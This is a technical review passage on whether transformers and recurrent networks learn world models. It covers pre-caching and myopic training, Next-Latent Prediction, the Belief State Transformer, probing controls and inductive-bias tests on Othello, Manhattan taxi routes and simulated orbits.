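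Pre-caching may matter more than its small share suggests, since the board code was much weaker after myopic training. This is possibly because later positions normally build on partial results from earlier ones, such as which discs a move flipped. But the myopic network also trained less stably and predicted moves less well, so its weaker board code might have other causes. The Othello results come from a single training run, and the attribution covers only the 16 central squares at every fourth move.

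### How much language models prepare for later tokens

A position may compute features for its own prediction that later positions also happen to need. Wu and colleagues call these features *breadcrumbs*. A myopic network can leave breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching. The *myopia gap*, the loss of a myopic network minus that of an ordinary one, therefore measures how much pre-caching helps. Both networks share weights across positions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of weight sharing.

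Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks with 124 million parameters from scratch on web text. The ordinary network had a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a network that could not use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33. The myopic network therefore kept most of the benefit of looking back, even without pre-caching. Preparing for later tokens also seems to make predictions of the next token only slightly worse. Another network, which used the ordinary network's frozen vectors for past positions and had to predict only its own next token, improved the loss by just 0.02.

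In the Pythia models, the gap grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching becomes more important with scale. However, they started these runs from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way, so the gap may partly reflect how much each model had to relearn.

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in 4-layer networks trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The myopic networks had a loss of 3.29 and the ordinary ones 2.53, so the ordinary networks typically gave the correct token about twice as much probability. This gap of 0.76 is surprising next to GPT-2's 0.12, since these networks are far smaller.

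The method may explain part of the difference. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after the network computes the keys and values of past tokens, so later losses can't train the weights that produce them. Wu and colleagues block it just before that computation, so later losses can still train those weights. The data and the amount of training also differ, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

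Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well on the myopic TinyStories networks as on the ordinary ones. The exception was a token's position in the original story. In the middle layers, pre-caching influenced this feature more than direct learning did.

Repeating a training run is too expensive for a large model, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation on Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. They removed one learned feature at a time and measured the ratio of the change in later predictions to the change in the next one. Features with very high or very low ratios were more often about code or formal structure. The features that mattered mostly for later predictions were less useful than others for predicting upcoming tokens with a linear map. A model can, for instance, store an opening bracket's type for later use without predicting the words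 before the closing bracket.

### Training a transformer to predict its own next vector

Ordinary training leads a transformer to store state only where that helps a prediction somewhere or happens as a by-product. Teoh and colleagues add a more explicit incentive. In Next-Latent Prediction (NextLat), a small network $f$ learns to predict the transformer's next final vector from its current one and the next token:

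$$\hat h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda_1\, D(h_{t+1}, \hat h_{t+1}) + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \hat h_{t+1})\big)$$

$D$ measures the distance between the real and the predicted vector, and the last term compares the token predictions made from each. The added terms treat the real $h_{t+1}$ as a fixed target, so through them training adjusts $f$ and the earlier vector $h_t$, which has to contain the information needed to predict $h_{t+1}$.

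In the lamp example, the final vector at "?" must differ depending on whether the answer is "on" or "off". The small network takes only "?" and the previous vector as input, so it can predict the vector at "?" correctly only if the previous vector already records the lamp's state. The same argument then applies one position further back. By the theorem of Teoh and colleagues described earlier, every final vector is a belief state if the next-token and next-vector predictions are both exact, even if training only involves predicting one vector ahead.

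A transformer trained with NextLat still has to compute the belief state afresh at each position from what its lower layers provide, rather than carry it forward. Later positions never read the final vector, and ordinary text generation doesn't use the small network.

To test whether NextLat improves a world model, Teoh and colleagues trained 48-layer transformers on random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The world state is the taxi's location on a map of 4,580 intersections. They compared NextLat with ordinary training and with two methods that predict several future tokens. Multi-token prediction predicts each future token separately, while joint prediction also uses the tokens in between. In all three alternatives to ordinary training, predictions extended eight steps beyond the next token.

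| | Ordinary | Multi-token | Joint | NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 85% | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Same continuation after two routes to one place | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Effective rank of the final vectors | 160.1 | 57.7 | 215.8 | 52.7 |

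The effective rank is roughly the number of directions over which the vectors spread. Every network was perfect at naming a legal next turn, so this test can't distinguish a good map from a poor one. A network with a perfect map would score 1.00 on the fourth measure, because two routes to the same intersection with the same destination leave the taxi in the same situation. NextLat came closest, but it still treated such routes differently in 29 percent of cases.

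A low effective rank is not enough to show that a network has merged equivalent histories. Multi-token prediction cut the effective rank almost as much as NextLat did, and the resulting model was equally robust to detours, but it was no better than a model with ordinary training at recognizing that two routes had led to the same place.

A test with shuffles of five objects gives better evidence that NextLat's vectors follow a consistent update rule. Teoh and colleagues trained a 2-layer transformer on sequences of 12 shuffles, and it failed on longer ones, as expected from its depth. They then gave the small network the transformer's vector for the first token and let it do every later update alone. The small network was more than 95 percent accurate on sequences of 36 shuffles, with fewer than half as many parameters as the transformer. This network is recurrent and carries the state. It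 learned its update rule from a transformer that can't apply the rule for as many steps, and training never had to run through the sequence one step at a time.

### Predicting from both ends

Hu and colleagues had earlier used a different objective to train belief states. Their Belief State Transformer has one encoder $F$ that reads the start of a sequence and another, $B$, that reads the end backward. From the two resulting vectors, the network predicts the token right after the start and the token right before the end:

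$$-\log P_{\text{next}}\big(x_{t+1} \mid F(x_{1:t}), B(x_{t+k:T})\big) - \log P_{\text{prev}}\big(x_{t+k-1} \mid F(x_{1:t}), B(x_{t+k:T})\big)$$

If these predictions are exact, the vector from $F$ is a belief state. Given only that vector, one can generate the last token of the sequence, then the one before it, and so on back to the present.

The sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, for which predicting each token separately fails, illustrate this. When the last letter is A, the middle letter is A after D but B after S, so the network can predict the middle letter correctly only if the vectors for D and S differ.

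The main test was the star graph puzzle, in which the network reads a list of connections and then writes out the path to the goal. Each point after the first choice has only one way onward, so an ordinary transformer soon learns to follow the connections without using the goal. Hu and colleagues prove that, once the transformer has learned this shortcut perfectly, learning the right first step is at least as hard as learning parity. Ordinary transformers chose a path at random, but the Belief State Transformer solved all three kinds of graph in the study. Removing either the backward encoder or the previous-token prediction reduced it to random choice. Small nonlinear probes could recover every later token of the path from the Belief State Transformer's forward vector, which they could not do for an ordinary transformer.

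In these experiments, changing the training objective changed both the stored information and the network's success. This is good evidence that the training objective, rather than the architecture, can cause a transformer's failure to store the future path. It doesn't establish that the network solves the task because it stores a belief state, since a richer training signal might also help it avoid the shortcut. In a harder version with a fixed set of 200,000 examples, the Belief State Transformer began to fail on graphs with seven arms of six points each, despite its theorem, while NextLat solved nearly all of them. NextLat also improved Mamba on a smaller graph, although Mamba already has a recurrent state.

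In the arithmetic game Countdown, a network must combine four numbers to reach a target. NextLat solved 54.8 percent of problems when looking one step beyond the next token, compared with 39.2 percent for multi-token prediction and 33.1 percent for ordinary training. With only the distance term added, NextLat still solved 50.7 percent, so most of the gain came from predicting the vector. But with a horizon of eight steps, NextLat solved 58.7 percent and multi-token prediction 57.3 percent, so a method that doesn't guarantee belief states can do almost as well if it looks far enough ahead.

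### Cost and scale

The Belief State Transformer takes a lot of compute to train because it learns from pairs of beginnings and endings, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the sequence length. On TinyStories, the original version trained about 15 times more slowly than an ordinary transformer and predicted the next token less well, with a loss of 1.013 against 0.929. A later version uses one encoder for both directions and trains on a 2 percent sample of the pairs. Its loss was 0.926, but it still trained almost four times more slowly than an ordinary transformer.

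Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. NextLat trained as fast as ordinary training when it predicted one step ahead, but predicting eight steps ahead cut the speed by 44 percent. The benefits were much smaller than on the puzzles. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 58.8 percent with ordinary training and 59.2 percent with the better version of NextLat. Perplexity, a measure of next-token error, rose slightly from 10.52 to 10.88.

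The small network was still useful on real text, where Teoh and colleagues used it to draft several tokens at a time for the transformer to check. Although training covered only two steps beyond the next token, the transformer accepted an average of 2.8 drafted tokens per check on code and 4.9 on books. This made generation 2.4 to 3.3 times faster.

Most developers of the largest models have so far adopted multi-token prediction. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with it. Part of the gradient from multi-token prediction is noise that interferes with learning, and removing that part improved next-token prediction at every size from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) argues that multi-token prediction pulls together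 histories that lead to the same future token but ignores the states in between, which can create shortcuts that the real situation would not allow.

Teoh and colleagues did not study the structure of the vectors that NextLat produces. It is still unclear whether a linear probe could read the taxi's location from them, or whether editing that location in the vectors would change the route.

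## What would show that each kind of network has a world model?

Teoh and colleagues say that NextLat produces a compact world model, which they judge by how compactly and consistently the network represents the taxi's situation. Other researchers look for different evidence. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that "world model" has no precise definition, and the definition chosen partly determines which designs can qualify.

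### Four criteria

The least demanding criterion is that a simple probe can read the world state from a network's activations. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) apply this criterion to networks that predict physical systems in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. As safeguards, they keep the network frozen, use a linear probe, and require the probe to keep working on systems unlike those in training.

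Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, also require a readable state, but they focus on world models that meet three further conditions. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read the state from the raw input. It is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read it from the network's output. It is *causal* if changing what the probe reads changes some aspect of the output to match. One of their examples is an LSTM that learned to write Amazon reviews one character at a time. A single neuron tracked whether the review was favorable, and fixing that neuron at 0 or 1 made the network write negative or positive text.

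These conditions exclude some impressive networks. The chess networks of Walker and Lyons output the whole board, so their representation of it is not emergent. A transformer's belief state for Mess3 is not emergent either, because it is a linear function of the next-token probabilities. The belief state for RRXOR is emergent, because many different belief states lead to the same prediction.

Beyond a readable state, Teoh and colleagues want a good world model to compress the past into a compact state and update it by a consistent rule. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave updates out of their definition. Every recurrent network has a consistent update rule by construction, even before training. Its state may still not be compact, since two histories that both leave the lamp on can lead to different recurrent states. A transformer that works out the lamp's state only at "?" has no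 such state to update, so it fails this criterion even if it always answers correctly.

That transformer would pass the test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which measures only behavior. To pass, a network must allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same situation, and it must tell different situations apart. A program that looks up every possible game of tic-tac-toe in a table would pass too. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use this example to argue that perfect behavior is not enough, because people who debate world models usually want to know how a system works and whether its success will carry over to new conditions.

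### Probing a recurrent network

If an LSTM or Mamba predicts perfectly, its complete recurrent state must determine the world state, by the sufficiency proof. Reading the world state from it with a powerful probe therefore adds little evidence. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information.

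A linear probe is more informative, but an untrained recurrent network also retains some of its history, and sometimes in a convenient form. Take the lamp with separate "on" and "off" buttons, and suppose that an untrained layer happens to multiply one number by 0.4 at every token, then adds 1 for "on" and subtracts 1 for "off". If someone last pressed a button $k$ tokens ago, that press contributes $0.4^k$ in size. All earlier presses together contribute less than

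$$\frac{0.4^{k+1}}{1-0.4} \approx 0.67 \times 0.4^k$$

so the sign of the number always gives the lamp's state, at least in exact arithmetic. A linear probe would read it perfectly from a layer that has learned nothing. The "learned" condition catches this case, because the same weights applied directly to the tokens work just as well.

The toggled lamp is a better test. An untrained linear layer computes only weighted sums of the past tokens, and no linear probe can tell from those sums whether the lamp has been toggled an odd or even number of times. An untrained LSTM applies nonlinear functions at every step, so an experimenter has to run one to find out how much a probe can read from it.

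On ordinary language, a probe can do almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model made of LSTMs, for parts of speech. A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 percent on its second, and 96.3 percent on an untrained LSTM that took ELMo's word vectors as input.

To find out what such scores mean, they invented *control tasks*. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 71.2 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was hardly more accurate on the real task, at 97.3 percent, but its control score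 of 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5, showed that it could have learned almost any labeling of the words. Selectivity also distinguished the networks that accuracy alone could not. The linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained LSTM.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still presents selectivity as the remedy for ambiguous probe scores. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so a probe does best on that task by pure memorization. The objection is even stronger for world states, because without context the token T reveals nothing about whether the lamp is on.

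A control for state tracking should match the shortcut that a probe might use, such as position in the sequence. In Othello, the number of moves played already determines how full the board is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two controls for position. The first gives all vectors from the same position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing the position. The second shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, which preserves the average for each position but removes any other link between the labels and the vectors. All 50 of the study's main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

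A failed probe is also hard to interpret. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested whether a frozen Mamba's recurrent state, which has taken in every earlier token, could serve as a summary of the text. In one setup, the representations taken from the raw state collapsed completely. If a recurrent network predicts well, a failure like this is evidence about how its state stores information, not about whether the information is there.

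### Probing a transformer

In a transformer, the information may be missing from the vector that the probe reads, for example when the network doesn't compute the lamp's state until it reaches "?". Intermediate states can be missing too. Tang and colleagues got the same result for the boxes with Llama-3.1-70B as with CodeLlama, so an experimenter who looked only for a box's earlier contents might wrongly conclude that the model can't compute the final ones.

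For the same reason, a probe's success is stronger evidence in a transformer than in a recurrent network. If a linear probe finds the lamp's state at a T, the transformer has done work that it could have left for later. If the probe is more powerful, it may have done that work itself. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that the first study of OthelloGPT used nonlinear probes, which misread 1.7 percent of squares on the trained network and 26.2 percent on an untrained one. The nonlinear probes were therefore right about almost three quarters of the squares on an untrained network, while the linear probes of Nanda and colleagues were right about 37 percent at most.

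| Result | If an LSTM or Mamba predicts well | If a transformer predicts well | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A powerful probe succeeds | Expected, because the state must be there | Possibly the probe's own work | The same probe on an untrained network |
| A linear probe succeeds | The state has a simple format | The network has worked out the state by this position | A linear probe on the raw tokens and on an untrained network |
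| A linear probe fails | Another format, or another layer | Another format, another layer, or not yet computed | Probing all recurrent states, or the position where the answer is due |

Whatever the baseline, only an intervention, such as Jiang's erasures or the edits to OthelloGPT, can test whether the network uses the information the probe reads. In a recurrent network, the intervention has to change the recurrent state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that in a transformer, all the information flowing from input to output passes through a layer's vectors only if the vectors at every position are taken together. An edit at a single position leaves the old facts at the other positions, where later layers can read them.

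Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that doesn't depend on trained probes. They trained seven kinds of transformer on Othello and found that a linear map could align the final vectors of one very closely with those of another. This shows that the networks have a lot in common, but not necessarily a representation of the board. The final vectors directly determine the predicted moves, so networks that predict the same legal moves should have similar final vectors even if they don't represent the board.

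### Do equal situations lead to equal behavior?

Behavioral tests apply to every design because they don't require knowing where a network stores the state. The obvious test is to check whether a network's next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has completely recovered the rules if its set of possible next tokens is always exactly right. But a network can be right almost always without having a world model. In their example, a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 rows, a move is legal as long as its column isn't full. A program that picks columns at random therefore plays a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

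Two different situations may allow the same next token and differ only later, as with the lamp, so Vafa and colleagues compare longer continuations. *Compression* is the share of cases in which a network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. For sequences that lead to different situations, they collect the shortest continuations that are possible after one but not the other. *Distinction recall* is the share of these continuations that the network also allows after only that one sequence, and *distinction precision* is the share of the network's own distinctions that are correct.

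They trained transformers on Manhattan taxi routes of three kinds, including the random walks that Teoh and colleagues later used.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe for location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
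| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Being able to read a state from a network does not guarantee that the network uses it consistently. The network trained on shortest paths meets the least demanding criterion, since a linear probe finds the taxi's location 91 percent of the time, far more often than in an untrained network. Yet the network treats two routes to the same situation alike in only 10 percent of cases, and random detours at one turn in ten ruin most of its routes.

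Compression is a strict measure, though. The network counts as allowing a turn if it gives the turn a probability above 1 percent, so a pair of routes can fail because one turn has a probability of 1.1 percent after one route and 0.9 percent after the other. This may be why the network trained on random walks scores only 0.50 even though it handles the detours in the table perfectly.

The training data mattered in Othello, too. A transformer trained on random legal games did well on all three measures, while one trained on championship games did poorly. None of these tests included a recurrent network.

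### The inductive-bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by some of the same researchers, does compare designs by testing how a network learns something new. A network given only a few examples has to fill in the rest from its own assumptions. If it represents sequences by the lamp's state, and is now trained to label T as 1 and TT as 0, it should also label TNTT as 1.

The researchers give every world state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labeled sequences. They do this with 100 different sets of labels and record what each copy predicts for other sequences. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state after sequence $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the prediction of the copy trained on dataset $D$. The two measures are

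$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j)\} \,\big|\, \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j)\} \,\big|\, \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big]$$

R-IB is high if the network gives the same label to situations that share a state. D-IB is high if it distinguishes between different states. The researchers rescale both so that a perfect score is 1. A network that always gave the same label would score 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB, and one that guessed at random would score about 0 on R-IB and about 1 on D-IB. The scores are therefore evidence that the network has picked up on the states only to the extent that their sum exceeds 1.

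In the first task, called the *lattice*, a walker on a line of five positions steps left, steps right or stays put, and never steps off either end. The second task is Othello. The table gives the scores of networks that first learned to predict the next token, and the brackets give the scores of networks fine-tuned from random weights.

| Design | Lattice: R-IB | D-IB | Sum minus 1 | Othello: R-IB | D-IB | Sum minus 1 |
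|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0.574 (0.346) | 0.803 (0.749) | 0.38 (0.10) | 0.632 (0.228) | 0.797 (0.990) | 0.43 (0.22) |
| LSTM | 0.782 (0.456) | 0.921 (0.718) | 0.70 (0.17) | 0.563 (0.438) | 0.610 (0.681) | 0.17 (0.12) |
| Transformer | 0.483 (0.268) | 0.677 (0.742) | 0.16 (0.01) | 0.703 (0.708) | 0.624 (0.843) | 0.33 (0.55) |
| Mamba | 0.571 (0.260) | 0.866 (0.771) | 0.44 (0.03) | 0.682 (0.303) | 0.728 (0.929) | 0.41 (0.23) |
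| Mamba-2 | 0.617 (0.244) | 0.864 (0.785) | 0.48 (0.03) | 0.653 (0.468) | 0.694 (0.896) | 0.35 (0.36) |

On the lattice, the transformer scores lowest on both measures and the LSTM highest. As the number of positions increases from two to five, every design goes from doing well to doing worse, and the transformer consistently scores below the others.

On Othello, no design comes close to treating the board as the state. The transformer is slightly better than the others at treating move sequences that reach the same board alike, but no better than it was without any training on the game, and the LSTM is now the worst. Untrained transformers may have an advantage here because the test sequences are different orders of the same few opening moves, and an untrained attention head averages over tokens in a way that depends little on their order.

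The networks seem to group boards by which moves are legal. The transformer's D-IB was 0.625 for pairs of different boards with different legal moves, but 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves. Mamba's scores were 0.729 and 0.485, and all five designs showed a gap in the same direction on both tasks. This agrees with Rofin and colleagues' finding that squares that don't affect the next move get little direct training signal.

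### Does recurrence favor world models?

The lattice results suggest that it does, but they are weak evidence for such a general claim. The LSTM had 2 layers and the transformer 12, which at equal width gives the transformer about nine times as many weights, and a smaller network may be less free to fit 100 examples in odd ways. The usual check, whether the top predicted next token is legal, doesn't help either. Every network passed it 100 percent of the time on the lattice, but staying put is always legal, so a network with no information about the walker's position could score just as well.

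On Othello, the ranking of the designs is unrelated to recurrence. The transformer ranks between two recurrent designs, Mamba-2 and the LSTM. The ranking also depends on the details of the test. With 500 labeled examples instead of 100, the transformer overtakes the plain recurrent network and Mamba-2 comes first.

The researchers also fine-tuned the networks on much larger sets of new questions about the Othello board, such as whether black or white has more discs. On that question, Mamba-2 reached 97.0 percent accuracy, the transformer 95.6, Mamba 93.7, the LSTM 90.1 and the plain recurrent network 79.2. So the transformer was among the best at transferring what it had learned. The plain recurrent network was the worst, even though it has the highest sum on Othello in the table above.

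*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* nevertheless concludes that networks with better inductive-bias scores transfer better. It bases this on correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 with the ratio of R-IB to 1 − D-IB, but reports them without their signs. For accuracy on a question about the edge squares, the published scores yield a correlation of −0.96, so the networks with higher ratios did worse. Most of that correlation comes from the untrained plain recurrent network, whose D-IB of 0.990 inflates its ratio to about 23.

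### Fine-tuning can change what it measures

A more basic objection to the inductive-bias probe is that fine-tuning alters the network under study. The dispute centers on a transformer that the researchers trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions followed no sensible law, and a program that searches for formulas found a different one for each of five samples.

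Internò and colleagues repeated the experiment, compared the network before and after fine-tuning, and found that its deeper layers had changed drastically. Fine-tuning had reduced the error by discarding quantities that vary along the orbit, such as speed and distance from the sun, and relying on constants such as mass. When they instead froze the network and fitted only a linear probe, they recovered the inverse-square law of gravity. They conclude that the network already contained this knowledge and that fine-tuning, the method used to test for it, destroyed it.

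But a readable force is weak evidence too. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's acceleration $a_t$ is nearly a linear function of three successive positions:

$$a_t \approx \frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

Any network that remembers the last two positions and accurately predicts the next one has all three positions. The linear probe may therefore find the force in a network that never uses it as a separate quantity. The fine-tuned network's failure is evidence about how it learns from new data, but it may reveal little about what the network computed before fine-tuning. The same objection applies to the lattice and Othello scores, which also come from fine-tuned copies, but nobody has compared those copies with the frozen networks in the same way.

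In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the failure on planets. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, and its token vectors never formed an accurate map of space. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance. When the researchers gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, the networks learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When they also restricted attention to the most recent positions, the networks learned to represent Newton's forces instead.

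For predicting an orbit, the two descriptions contain the same information. Given the sun's mass, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it, and vice versa. The ellipse network would fail a test that looked only for forces, even though it has a sufficient statistic in another form. The experiment also bears on recurrence, because both networks were transformers and differed in how much of the past they could attend to. Limited access to the past may favor a step-by-step model, but that pressure would not apply to a recurrent network whose state could store the ellipse.
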